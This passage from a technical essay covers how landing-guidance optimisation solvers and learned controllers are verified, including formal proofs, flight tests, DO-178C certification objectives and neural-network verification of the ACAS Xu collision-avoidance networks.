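This difference is the duality gap. The objective value of plan x can exceed that of the best plan by at most this gap. Dueri's solver works on both problems at once and stops when the gap is small enough, below 10⁻⁹ in the flight-processor tests.

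A separate and much simpler program can check the result. It multiplies out the two sets of equations, confirms that x and s lie inside the cones, and subtracts one objective value from the other. A faulty solver might still deliver its answer late or not at all, but the checker would reject a bad plan, apart from small rounding errors. This removes most of the need to trust the solver. A trained network's output cannot be checked this way, because it comes without any bound on how much better another command might have been.

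The check compares the plan with the equations, so it will pass a plan based on the wrong mass or position. The solver can also finish without an answer. Dueri and colleagues add two variables, τ and κ, whose final values show the outcome. If τ is positive, dividing x by τ gives the optimal plan. If τ is zero and κ is positive, either the primal or the dual problem has no solution, and the signs of bᵀy and cᵀx show which. If both are zero, the numbers were too badly scaled for the solver to find a plan or prove that none exists.

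### Proving the code correct

Mistakes are easy to make when turning such rules into code. The paper by Dueri and colleagues gives the test for an infeasible primal problem with the wrong sign in its list of outcomes and the correct one in its pseudocode. Formal verification is meant to catch such errors by proving that a program meets its specification.

Davy and colleagues built a generator that produces C code for an interior-point method along with a formal statement of what each function must do. One small function, for example, must set one array to −1 times another and change nothing else in memory. Frama-C turns each statement into logical formulas, which automatic provers check. The generator splits the program into many small functions because the provers cannot handle large ones.

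The specification for the whole solver requires that, if the solver starts from a point inside the limits and near the centre of the barrier, it ends at a point inside the limits whose objective value is within a chosen distance of the optimum.

Solvers normally iterate until the error is small enough, which does not guarantee that they will stop. Davy and colleagues instead calculate the number of iterations in advance from the theoretical bound and run exactly that many. This makes termination provable, but the solver can no longer finish early. On Dueri's landing problem, that could mean thousands of iterations instead of 11.

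Davy and colleagues produced the first formal proof of an interior-point method at the level of its code. The proof covers linear programs, in which every constraint is linear, but landing guidance also needs second-order cone constraints. They entered some of the mathematics as axioms, including a theorem about the derivatives of the barrier, so the proof depends on whether they stated these axioms correctly.

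Davy and colleagues' proof also treats every number as exact, but a computer normally stores about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. At a distance d from a limit, the curvature of the barrier is 1/d². If d is 10⁻⁹, the curvature is 10¹⁸, and adding 1 to a number that large doesn't change the stored value. Interior-point solvers usually work well despite this rounding, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

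In *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* (2020), Cohen, Feron and Garoche dealt with rounding by choosing a simpler algorithm, the ellipsoid method. The method starts with an ellipsoid that contains the optimum, cuts it in half through its centre and discards the half that cannot contain the optimum. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. They annotated C code for the method so that a computer could check it, analysed its rounding errors and applied it to helicopter control.

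The ellipsoid method is much slower. The standard bound on its number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables. For a landing plan with 220 unknowns, narrowing the search region by a factor of a billion in every direction could take about two million steps. Neither of these proofs covers the kind of solver that has guided a rocket.

### What successive convexification gives up

Lossless convexification treats the lander as a point and leaves turning the vehicle to other software. This doesn't work well if the plan depends on which way the lander faces. A lander that uses a camera to look for rocks, for example, must keep the landing site in view while it steers.

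In *Dual Quaternion Based Powered Descent Guidance with State-Triggered Constraints* (2019), Reynolds, Szmuk and colleagues plan all six degrees of freedom together, three for position and three for orientation. They represent both with a set of eight numbers called a dual quaternion, so that some of the limits linking position and orientation become convex. Their method can also require the camera to face the landing site only while the vehicle is within a certain range of distances from it.

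The equations of motion remain non-convex, so the planners use successive convexification, which bases each approximation on the previous plan. The minimum-thrust limit is one reason the result is only locally optimal. *Post-Flight Performance Analysis of Navigation and Advanced Guidance Algorithms*, by Fritz, Doll and colleagues, describes a planner that NASA tested on Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. This planner replaces the true limit with a simpler one, which requires the new thrust at each time point to have at least the minimum strength when measured along the direction of the previous plan's thrust.

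Every thrust that meets this condition also meets the true limit, so the approximation is safe. But suppose the minimum is 2 kN and the previous plan pushes left. The new plan must then push left with at least 2 kN, so if the best plan pushes right, the solver may never find it. The duality gap doesn't reveal this, because it measures the plan only against other plans that satisfy the approximation.

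An infeasibility report also no longer proves that the original problem has no solution. Suppose that x must satisfy x² = 4 and lie between −3 and 3. Replacing x² with its tangent at x = 0.5 gives x = 4.25, which is out of range. The approximate problem therefore has no solution, although x = 2 solves the original.

Kamath, Elango and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Sequential Conic Optimization for Multi-Phase Rocket Landing Guidance*, avoid such false reports by giving the planner two copies of the vehicle's path. One copy must obey the equations of motion, and the other must stay within the limits on position, speed and attitude. A large penalty on the difference between them pushes them to match. Each approximate problem then has a solution, but the solution is a usable plan only if the two copies match. The flight software must check this at the end, and a mismatch does not prove that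 a landing is impossible.

Kamath and colleagues also replace the interior-point solver with a first-order method, which uses only simple multiplications and projections and never factorises a matrix. Each iteration takes little computation, but high accuracy needs many iterations. In theory the duality gap varies inversely with the square of the number of iterations, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes about three times as many. Starting each solution from the previous one helps reduce the number needed. According to Sprague, a solver of this type cut the code for six-degree-of-freedom guidance by two orders of magnitude, ran more than five times as fast as its predecessor and took less than a second on NASA's flight computer.

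*Onboard Trajectory Optimization for Rocket Landing Considering Aerodynamic Lift and Drag* (Jang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses successive convexification to plan a booster landing on Earth. The model includes drag and lift, which depend on the angle at which the booster meets the air. Minimum-fuel plans tend to burn at full throttle until just before touchdown, so a small error can cause a hard landing. Jang and colleagues therefore end the optimised plan above the pad. From there, the booster follows a fixed deceleration to the ground, which uses more fuel but is safer.

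### Flight tests

In a closed-loop flight test, the vehicle follows the algorithm's plan, while in an open-loop test, the algorithm runs on board but the vehicle's own guidance controls the flight.

| Flight | Method | Did it command the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Xombie test rocket, 2012 | Lossless convexification | Yes, perhaps with a plan computed beforehand |
| Xombie test rocket, 2013 | Lossless convexification | Yes, with a plan computed on board |
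| New Shepard, 2020 | Successive convexification | No |
| SLIM Moon lander, 2024 | Polynomial guidance | Yes |

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led the Xombie flights to test an algorithm called G-FOLD (Guidance for Fuel Optimal Large Diverts). Xombie was a small rocket built by Masten Space Systems that took off and landed vertically. In 2012 it flew 650 metres sideways to its landing site. According to Dueri's thesis, the custom solver was on board in both 2012 and 2013. But JPL described the 2013 test as the "first flight testing of real-time G-FOLD", so a computer on the ground may have planned the 2012 flight.

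In the most demanding test, on 20 September 2013, Xombie first flew diagonally away from its target, as a lander might after a badly placed parachute descent. G-FOLD then computed a path back during the flight. The rocket followed this path, which crossed over itself, for 0.8 kilometres and landed accurately. NASA estimated that the algorithm could give a lander of Curiosity's class six times the sideways range that Curiosity's own software allowed.

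Dueri and colleagues report three flights in which their solver guided the rocket, and they believe that no one had previously used embedded convex optimisation to control such a large vehicle. Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, but they show that navigation, solver and control can work together on a real vehicle, which simulations of the solver alone cannot show. SpaceX also uses custom convex-optimisation code to land its orbital rockets, according to Davy and colleagues.

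The New Shepard test was part of SPLICE, a NASA project to develop precision landing. The rocket climbed to about 100 kilometres and landed under its own guidance while the dual-quaternion planner ran alongside. The planner completed only three cycles in flight. Each plan used only ten time points, and each solution took no more than 3 of the 5 seconds allowed.

After the flight, Fritz and colleagues changed some settings so that the planner would start earlier, then ran it again on recorded data. A laser sensor that measures range and speed had failed before launch, so they used simulated readings in its place. All the plans stayed within their limits. But the rocket never followed any of them, so a poor plan could not worsen the starting point of the next one, as it could in a closed loop. At the time of Sprague's report, NASA planned to test the faster successor in closed loop in 2025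 on Masten's Xogdor rocket.

Japan's SLIM spacecraft landed within 100 metres of its target on the Moon in January 2024 without convex optimisation. *On-orbit operation results of the powered descent guidance algorithm* (Ueda, Ito and colleagues, 2025) reports that SLIM's guidance software described the path by polynomials in time. The powered descent had three engine burns separated by coasting periods. Before each burn, the spacecraft photographed the surface to determine its position and computed the path that its controller followed during the burn.

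SLIM's guidance also had a learned component. During the actual landing, machine learning and navigation data together corrected the start time of each burn, while the polynomials determined the path. Ueda and colleagues credit this combination with a guidance accuracy of 0.2 per cent. The learned component did not produce the steering commands.

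## What DO-178C asks of airborne software and where neural networks do not fit

The convex planners flew on rockets, which do not have to meet DO-178C, the usual standard for software on certified aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organisation, wrote the standard with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The first version appeared in 1982, and the current one, which regulators recognised in 2013, is still the base standard. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software as work in progress.

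DO-178C sets objectives, which are statements about the software or its development that must be true, and names the documents that should contain the evidence. It does not prescribe how to write a program.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Thrust reversers turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. In flight, they could make it uncontrollable. In simplified form, the path from this hazard to the software looks like this:

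1. Safety engineers classify deployment in flight as catastrophic.
2. They write a system requirement that the reversers must not deploy in flight.
3. Software engineers turn their share of this into a high-level requirement. The software may command deployment only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust and at least one main landing-gear leg carries weight.
4. Low-level requirements add what a programmer needs to know, such as which signals to read and what to do if one is missing.
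5. A programmer writes the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

At each step, engineers check that the new level satisfies the one above. Some details do not come from a higher level, such as how long a weight switch must stay closed before the software accepts its signal. The standard calls these derived requirements. Developers must report them to the safety engineers, because a detail that looks harmless to a programmer may create a hazard.

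The worst failure that the software could cause or contribute to determines its design assurance level. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the number of objectives for levels A to D:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
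| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

At Level D, developers mainly test the finished program against its high-level requirements. Level C adds 36 objectives, many of which concern the program's internals, including its low-level requirements, architecture and source code. Level B adds only seven. Level A adds two more, which are the stricter coverage in the table and a check on any executable code that the compiler produced without a direct counterpart in the source.

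The higher levels also require more independence, meaning that the person who checks an item must not be the one who wrote it. Level B requires independence for more than ten of the checks, and Level A extends it to others.

### Traceability, testing and coverage

Developers keep a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Such code is dangerous because no test checks what it does.

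Developers write the tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) advises against writing them from the code, because a tester who does so tends to assume that whatever the code does is right and cannot notice a feature that the programmer left out.

Tests that cover every requirement may still not run all of the code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code and its decision logic these tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Writing a test only to run that code would defeat the purpose of the measurement, which is to find functions that are not in the requirements.

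Running every statement is a weak check. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which one test runs every statement but would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The rule for the thrust reversers has the form "A and (B or C)". A means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B that the left leg carries weight and C that the right leg does. Four tests are enough:

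| Test | A | B | C | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different outcomes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Exhaustive testing would need all eight combinations of true and false.

In general, a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for exhaustive testing. The difference is small for most decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the Level A software of five avionics units, in which more than 80 per cent of about 20,000 logical expressions had only one condition, but two had at least 36. Exhaustively testing a decision with 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

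The smaller number of tests can miss errors, so full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the right answer, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet this program would deploy the reversers whenever the right leg carries weight, even during take-off. Replacing the second test with one in which A and B are false and C is true would expose the mistake, while still giving full coverage of the correct rule with four tests.

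Test results are useful only if the program tested is the one that flies. Configuration management ensures this. Developers label every version of every item, control changes and keep old versions so they can rebuild them. They also record which compiler version they used, because another could produce slightly different executable code from the same source. Loading controls ensure that only authorised software reaches the aircraft.

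### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C rarely gives reasons for its objectives. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a conclusion. The conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two main claims:

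- The high-level requirements correctly carry out the system requirements given to the software.
- The executable code correctly carries out the high-level requirements.

Other arguments give grounds for believing these claims. They cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and whether the testing was thorough enough. Everything that Level A adds to Level B belongs to this second group, so the extra work makes the existing claims more credible without supporting any new claim about the software.

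The objectives are meant to show that the code does what the requirements state and nothing else. Software that meets them is correct, but not necessarily safe. Holloway and Graydon point out that correctness implies safety here only because a separate process is responsible for putting everything needed for safety into the requirements. If that process fails, developers can follow DO-178C and still correctly implement a bad requirement.

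This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's design let it act on a single sensor and act again after the pilots had countered it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software had done what its requirements specified, so tests based on those requirements would have passed, whatever their coverage.

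Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard seldom explains why a particular group of objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote it largely agreed on which objectives to include, but agreed much less on the reasons for them. This makes the standard harder to adapt to learned controllers. If an objective does not work for a neural network, engineers need to know what purpose it served before they can choose a substitute.

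### Why regulators rely on process

Nobody can fly the three billion failure-free hours needed to show that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from assuming that failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

e^(−λT).

For λ = 10⁻⁹, this falls to 5 per cent when T = 10⁹ × ln 20, which gives 95 per cent confidence.

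Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this limit and found none that worked:

- **Testing many copies at once.** For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years on average before a single failure.
- **Extrapolating from past repairs.** Software fails less often as developers remove its faults, so a model could predict its future reliability. But the remaining faults show up more and more rarely. For all six programs in one experiment, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of years.
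- **Running several versions.** If different teams write the same program and the computers vote, the system could be far more reliable than any one version, provided that the versions fail independently. An experiment by Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. They failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Faster computers can now simulate far more flying. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the result depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges each outcome can be trusted.

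Regulators therefore rely on development assurance instead. Butler and Finelli's analysis explains why they need an alternative to testing, but it does not show that development assurance is good enough. In an earlier paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the same two critics, Littlewood and Strigini, calculate how little a method's good record proves. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will fall short.

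Aviation software has a good record, but Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work.

Rushby and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is notable because Littlewood and Strigini are among them. They argue that development evidence supports a different claim, namely that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability that this is true, and let q be the probability that the software fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

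p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below p. If the evidence justifies a p of 0.99, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the software will never fail on any aircraft of that type. Flight tests and early service provide evidence about the remaining 1 per cent. A thousand test flights are not enough evidence for a hundred million flights, but they may justify the first six months with a few aircraft, and that experience may then justify another six months with a larger fleet.

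This explains how the present system could work, but someone still has to estimate p. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers for their estimates and checking how many approved systems later failed. Bishop, a software-reliability researcher at City University London, adds two reasons why the software may not have to be so reliable. Something outside the software may keep a failure from causing an accident, and developers correct faults found in service. The correction may come too late for the first aircraft affected, so outside protection matters most for failures that are immediately dangerous.

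### Where a neural network fits

Much of DO-178C applies easily to a neural network with fixed weights. The program that runs the network is a short series of multiplications and additions. Developers can write requirements for this program, trace them to the code and test it. It performs the same steps for every input, so its running time and memory use are predictable. The weights are a file of numbers, which developers can label and control like any other file.

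Developers need to check that the network behaves the same after it moves to the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that training uses powerful computers and software that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment. Moving the network to a small flight computer can introduce subtle differences, which developers can look for by comparing the two versions on the same inputs.

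The objectives that fail are the ones meant to show that the program's behaviour is the behaviour that someone required.

### One test can cover everything

A landing controller of the size that Holt and colleagues trained has three layers of 32 units. If each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero when the sum is negative, the code contains only two kinds of decision: whether there are more units to compute, and whether the sum is negative. A single input will almost certainly make some of the 96 sums negative and others positive, so one test runs every statement and takes every decision both ways. Because each decision contains only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC, the coverage required for Level A.

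If we replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one test would almost certainly still achieve full coverage of the code, although the controller would be useless. Coverage analysis can find unrequested functions in ordinary software because they usually have their own lines of code, but unwanted behaviour in a network uses the same lines as everything else.

Testers could instead record which units are off for each input. But 96 units have up to 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) combinations of on and off. Although many can never occur, far too many may remain to test, and none traces to a requirement that states its purpose.

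This also weakens requirements-based testing. A conventional program often treats a range of inputs the same way, so a few tests in the middle and at the edges can represent the rest. A network's ranges come from training and need not match any distinction in the requirements. Correct commands at 900 and 1,000 metres do not by themselves show that the command at 950 metres is correct.

### No requirement explains a single weight

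A reviewer can find the requirement that explains why the reverser code checks the weight switches. But no requirement calls for any particular one of the landing controller's roughly 2,500 adjustable values, most of which affect its commands in many different flight states.

Developers could formally satisfy traceability by linking the whole network to the whole set of requirements, but they could not use those links to find missing or unwanted functions.

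Developers could also treat the weights as data. DO-178C allows for files of parameters that are loaded separately from the program, but it requires each file to be correct and complete. Nobody can judge that by reading a file of weights, so developers have to find out how the network behaves.

The same difficulty appears if we treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. Programmers can implement it exactly, and tests can confirm that the executable code gives the same outputs. The standard also requires the low-level requirements to comply with the high-level ones, but nobody knows how to show this by inspection. In ordinary software, reviewers can follow the reasoning programmers used to derive the low-level requirements from the high-level ones, whereas training produces the network without any such reasoning to review.

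### Data takes the place of some requirements

Engineers cannot write a complete set of rules for some tasks, such as recognising which patterns of pixels form a runway, so thousands of labelled images partly define what the network should do. A gap in those images has the same effect as a missing requirement. If no image shows a wet runway at dusk, the correct output for that case is undefined.

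A landing controller is easier to specify as a whole. The vehicle must reach the pad at a low enough speed without running out of fuel. This requirement covers the entire flight but does not give the right throttle setting for each state along the way. If the network learns by imitation, its training examples supply that setting at sampled points, and the network determines it everywhere else.

Independence also loses some of its value. A second team can assemble the test data without seeing the first team's work, but if both teams use the same simulator, both sets of data will contain the simulator's errors.

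The problem also affects the argument that good software may have no faults at all. If testers know that a network sometimes gives dangerously wrong outputs, p is zero and only the shrinking term remains. If such a network causes a failure on average once in a million flights, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million flights without a failure, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing ten million. To restore the argument, developers would have to show that the network's errors are always small enough to be harmless, or that something else on the aircraft catches them.

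Industry committees have studied these problems for several years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards suit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own, and new rules for machine learning are being drafted in response. Neural networks conflict least with DO-178C at Level D, where the standard calls for neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, and most at Level A, where a controller that lands passenger aircraft would probably belong.

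### Proof as a substitute for coverage

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. They must write the relevant requirements in a precise mathematical notation and use an analysis method that never declares a false property true. Where proof replaces testing, they must also show that the proof covers each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. These checks replace the usual measurement of structural coverage.

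Proving that a requirement holds suits a neural network better than counting lines of code. For example, a requirement might set the minimum throttle for a booster that is below 500 metres and falling faster than 80 metres per second. A test checks one such state, while a proof can cover every state in that range, including those between the training examples, without explaining any individual weight. Researchers have proved properties of this kind for small collision-avoidance networks.

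The method requires a precise property to prove. Developers can define one in terms of altitude and speed, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that shows a runway. It is also difficult to write enough requirements to rule out every dangerous command in every state where the network will operate. For example, a network could satisfy a minimum throttle requirement and still tip the booster over by pointing the engine the wrong way.

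Even then, the proof concerns a mathematical description of the network and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof cannot remove doubt about whether such a description matches the real world. DO-333 therefore still requires some tests on the actual flight computer. If the proof covers only the network's outputs, the developers still need closed-loop verification.

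## Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table

Researchers developed many methods for proving properties of neural networks on one set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Once a second, ACAS Xu compares the aircraft it protects (the ownship) with a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship need not turn. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right.

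ACAS Xu's logic is a table with a score for every advisory in every situation. Engineers can compare a neural network with the table it replaces, which makes ACAS Xu an unusually good test case for learned controllers.

### How engineers computed the table

Engineers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the advisory and chance. Seven quantities describe the state:

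- the distance between the aircraft
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory, which helps to keep the advice consistent

The model penalises collisions and also disruptive alerts. A method called dynamic programming then computes the score Q of each advisory a in each state s:

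Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory in s′. The calculation works backwards from the end of the encounter, so each score accounts for everything that may follow. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the measured state and issues the advisory with the highest score there.

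The table has 120 million grid points with five scores each, and takes up more than 2 gigabytes (GB). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that this is its size after engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing points where the scores change smoothly. It was still too large for existing certified avionics, which had room for about 120 megabytes (MB), and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

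### From one table to 45 networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights, which needs only 2.4 MB. Its best advisory differed from the table's at 2.02 per cent of the grid points, or about 2.4 million states.

A network trained the usual way, by minimising the squared error in the scores, reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. This raised the figure to 90 to 94 per cent.

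The large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. The versions that other researchers later studied have six hidden layers of 50 units each and about 13,000 adjustable values per network. All 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

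In simulation, the first set of small networks had 25 per cent more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that made the table's scores jump, which a continuous function cannot easily approximate. Julian and colleagues removed this penalty before training and added it back to the networks' outputs. They also changed the training to account for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

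The final networks had 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. That is about 20 fewer near-collisions over all 10 million encounters, a difference that could be chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent for the table.

A network can outperform the table it copies because it varies smoothly between grid points, whereas the table jumps from one point to the next. But for the same reason, it can match the table at every grid point and still give a bad advisory between them.

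### Splitting cases only when necessary

A property of a network consists of a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One example is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within the range whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between grid points.

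The ACAS Xu networks use rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). If we knew which units were on, every output would be a linear function of the inputs, and a computer could quickly search for a counterexample. But the 300 units in each network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of on and off, which is too many to search one by one.

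Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoid trying them all. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems:

1. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate numbers, and at first ignores the rule that connects them.
2. It looks for numbers that satisfy the network's linear equations and the required ranges.
3. If a unit breaks its rule, the algorithm changes that unit's input or output, then repairs any equations or ranges that this disturbs.
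4. If it has had to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off.
5. Along the way, it calculates tighter ranges for all the numbers. If a unit's input must be positive, the unit is on, and if it must be negative, the unit is off. Neither needs a split.

If every unit obeys its rule, the numbers describe a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

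We can do this by hand for a network that Katz and colleagues also use as an example. It has one input x and two units. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x. The output y is the sum of the units' outputs, so it equals the absolute value of x. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.2 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The verifier looks for an x in that range for which y is at least 1.2.

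It might start with x = 0 and set the first unit's output to 1.2. This gives the required y, but the unit's input is 0, so its output should be 0 too. Raising the input to 1.2 would make x equal to 1.2, which is out of range. With x = 1, the first unit supplies only 1, and the second would have to supply the missing 0.2 although its input is −1. The verifier therefore splits on the first unit:

- **First unit on.** Then x is at least 0, so the second unit's input is at most 0 and it outputs zero. This leaves y = x, which is at most 1.
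- **First unit off.** Then x is at most 0, so the second unit passes on its input. This leaves y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.2, so the property holds. One split was enough to cover all four patterns. If we had instead tried to prove that y stays below 0.5, the verifier could have found the counterexample x = 0.5 without splitting, by setting the first unit's output to 0.5 and correcting that unit's input to match.

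Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. In practice, after their algorithm had split on about 10 per cent of the units in an ACAS Xu network, the tighter ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on up to 45. These are six of them:

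| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | Held for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Held for 1 network, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Held for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
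| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Held for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

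Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real fault, where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on these networks. The best of them solved three of eight simpler queries, with four hours allowed for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. However, it rounded its numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its proofs were therefore not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

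### Neural-network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition compared 13 tools on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

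The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, now as 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and showed that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved many of them in about two seconds each.

The tool is fast largely because it encloses each unit's output between straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (1 + z)/2. In the two-unit example, the first output is therefore at most (1 + x)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves that y stays below 1.2 without any splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less tightly and the tool still has to split, but a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

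How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed only one pixel to change. It solved only 38 of 60 problems on image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, though the organisers had deliberately included many hard cases. An ACAS Xu network is easier to verify partly because it has only five inputs.

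In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that a property holds is much harder, because the competition does not yet require tools to supply a proof that other software could check. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. Convex solvers already supply checkable evidence when they report that a landing is infeasible.

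Vibecheck took second place and gave no wrong answers in the main part. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Checkable proofs are more valuable when tools are built this quickly, since reviewers would otherwise have to trust a large amount of new code.

### Correct advisories can still lead to a collision

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions in closed loop and found that they do not.

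Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. These assumptions favoured the networks. The encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

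The search runs backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small regions according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the last advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 regions.
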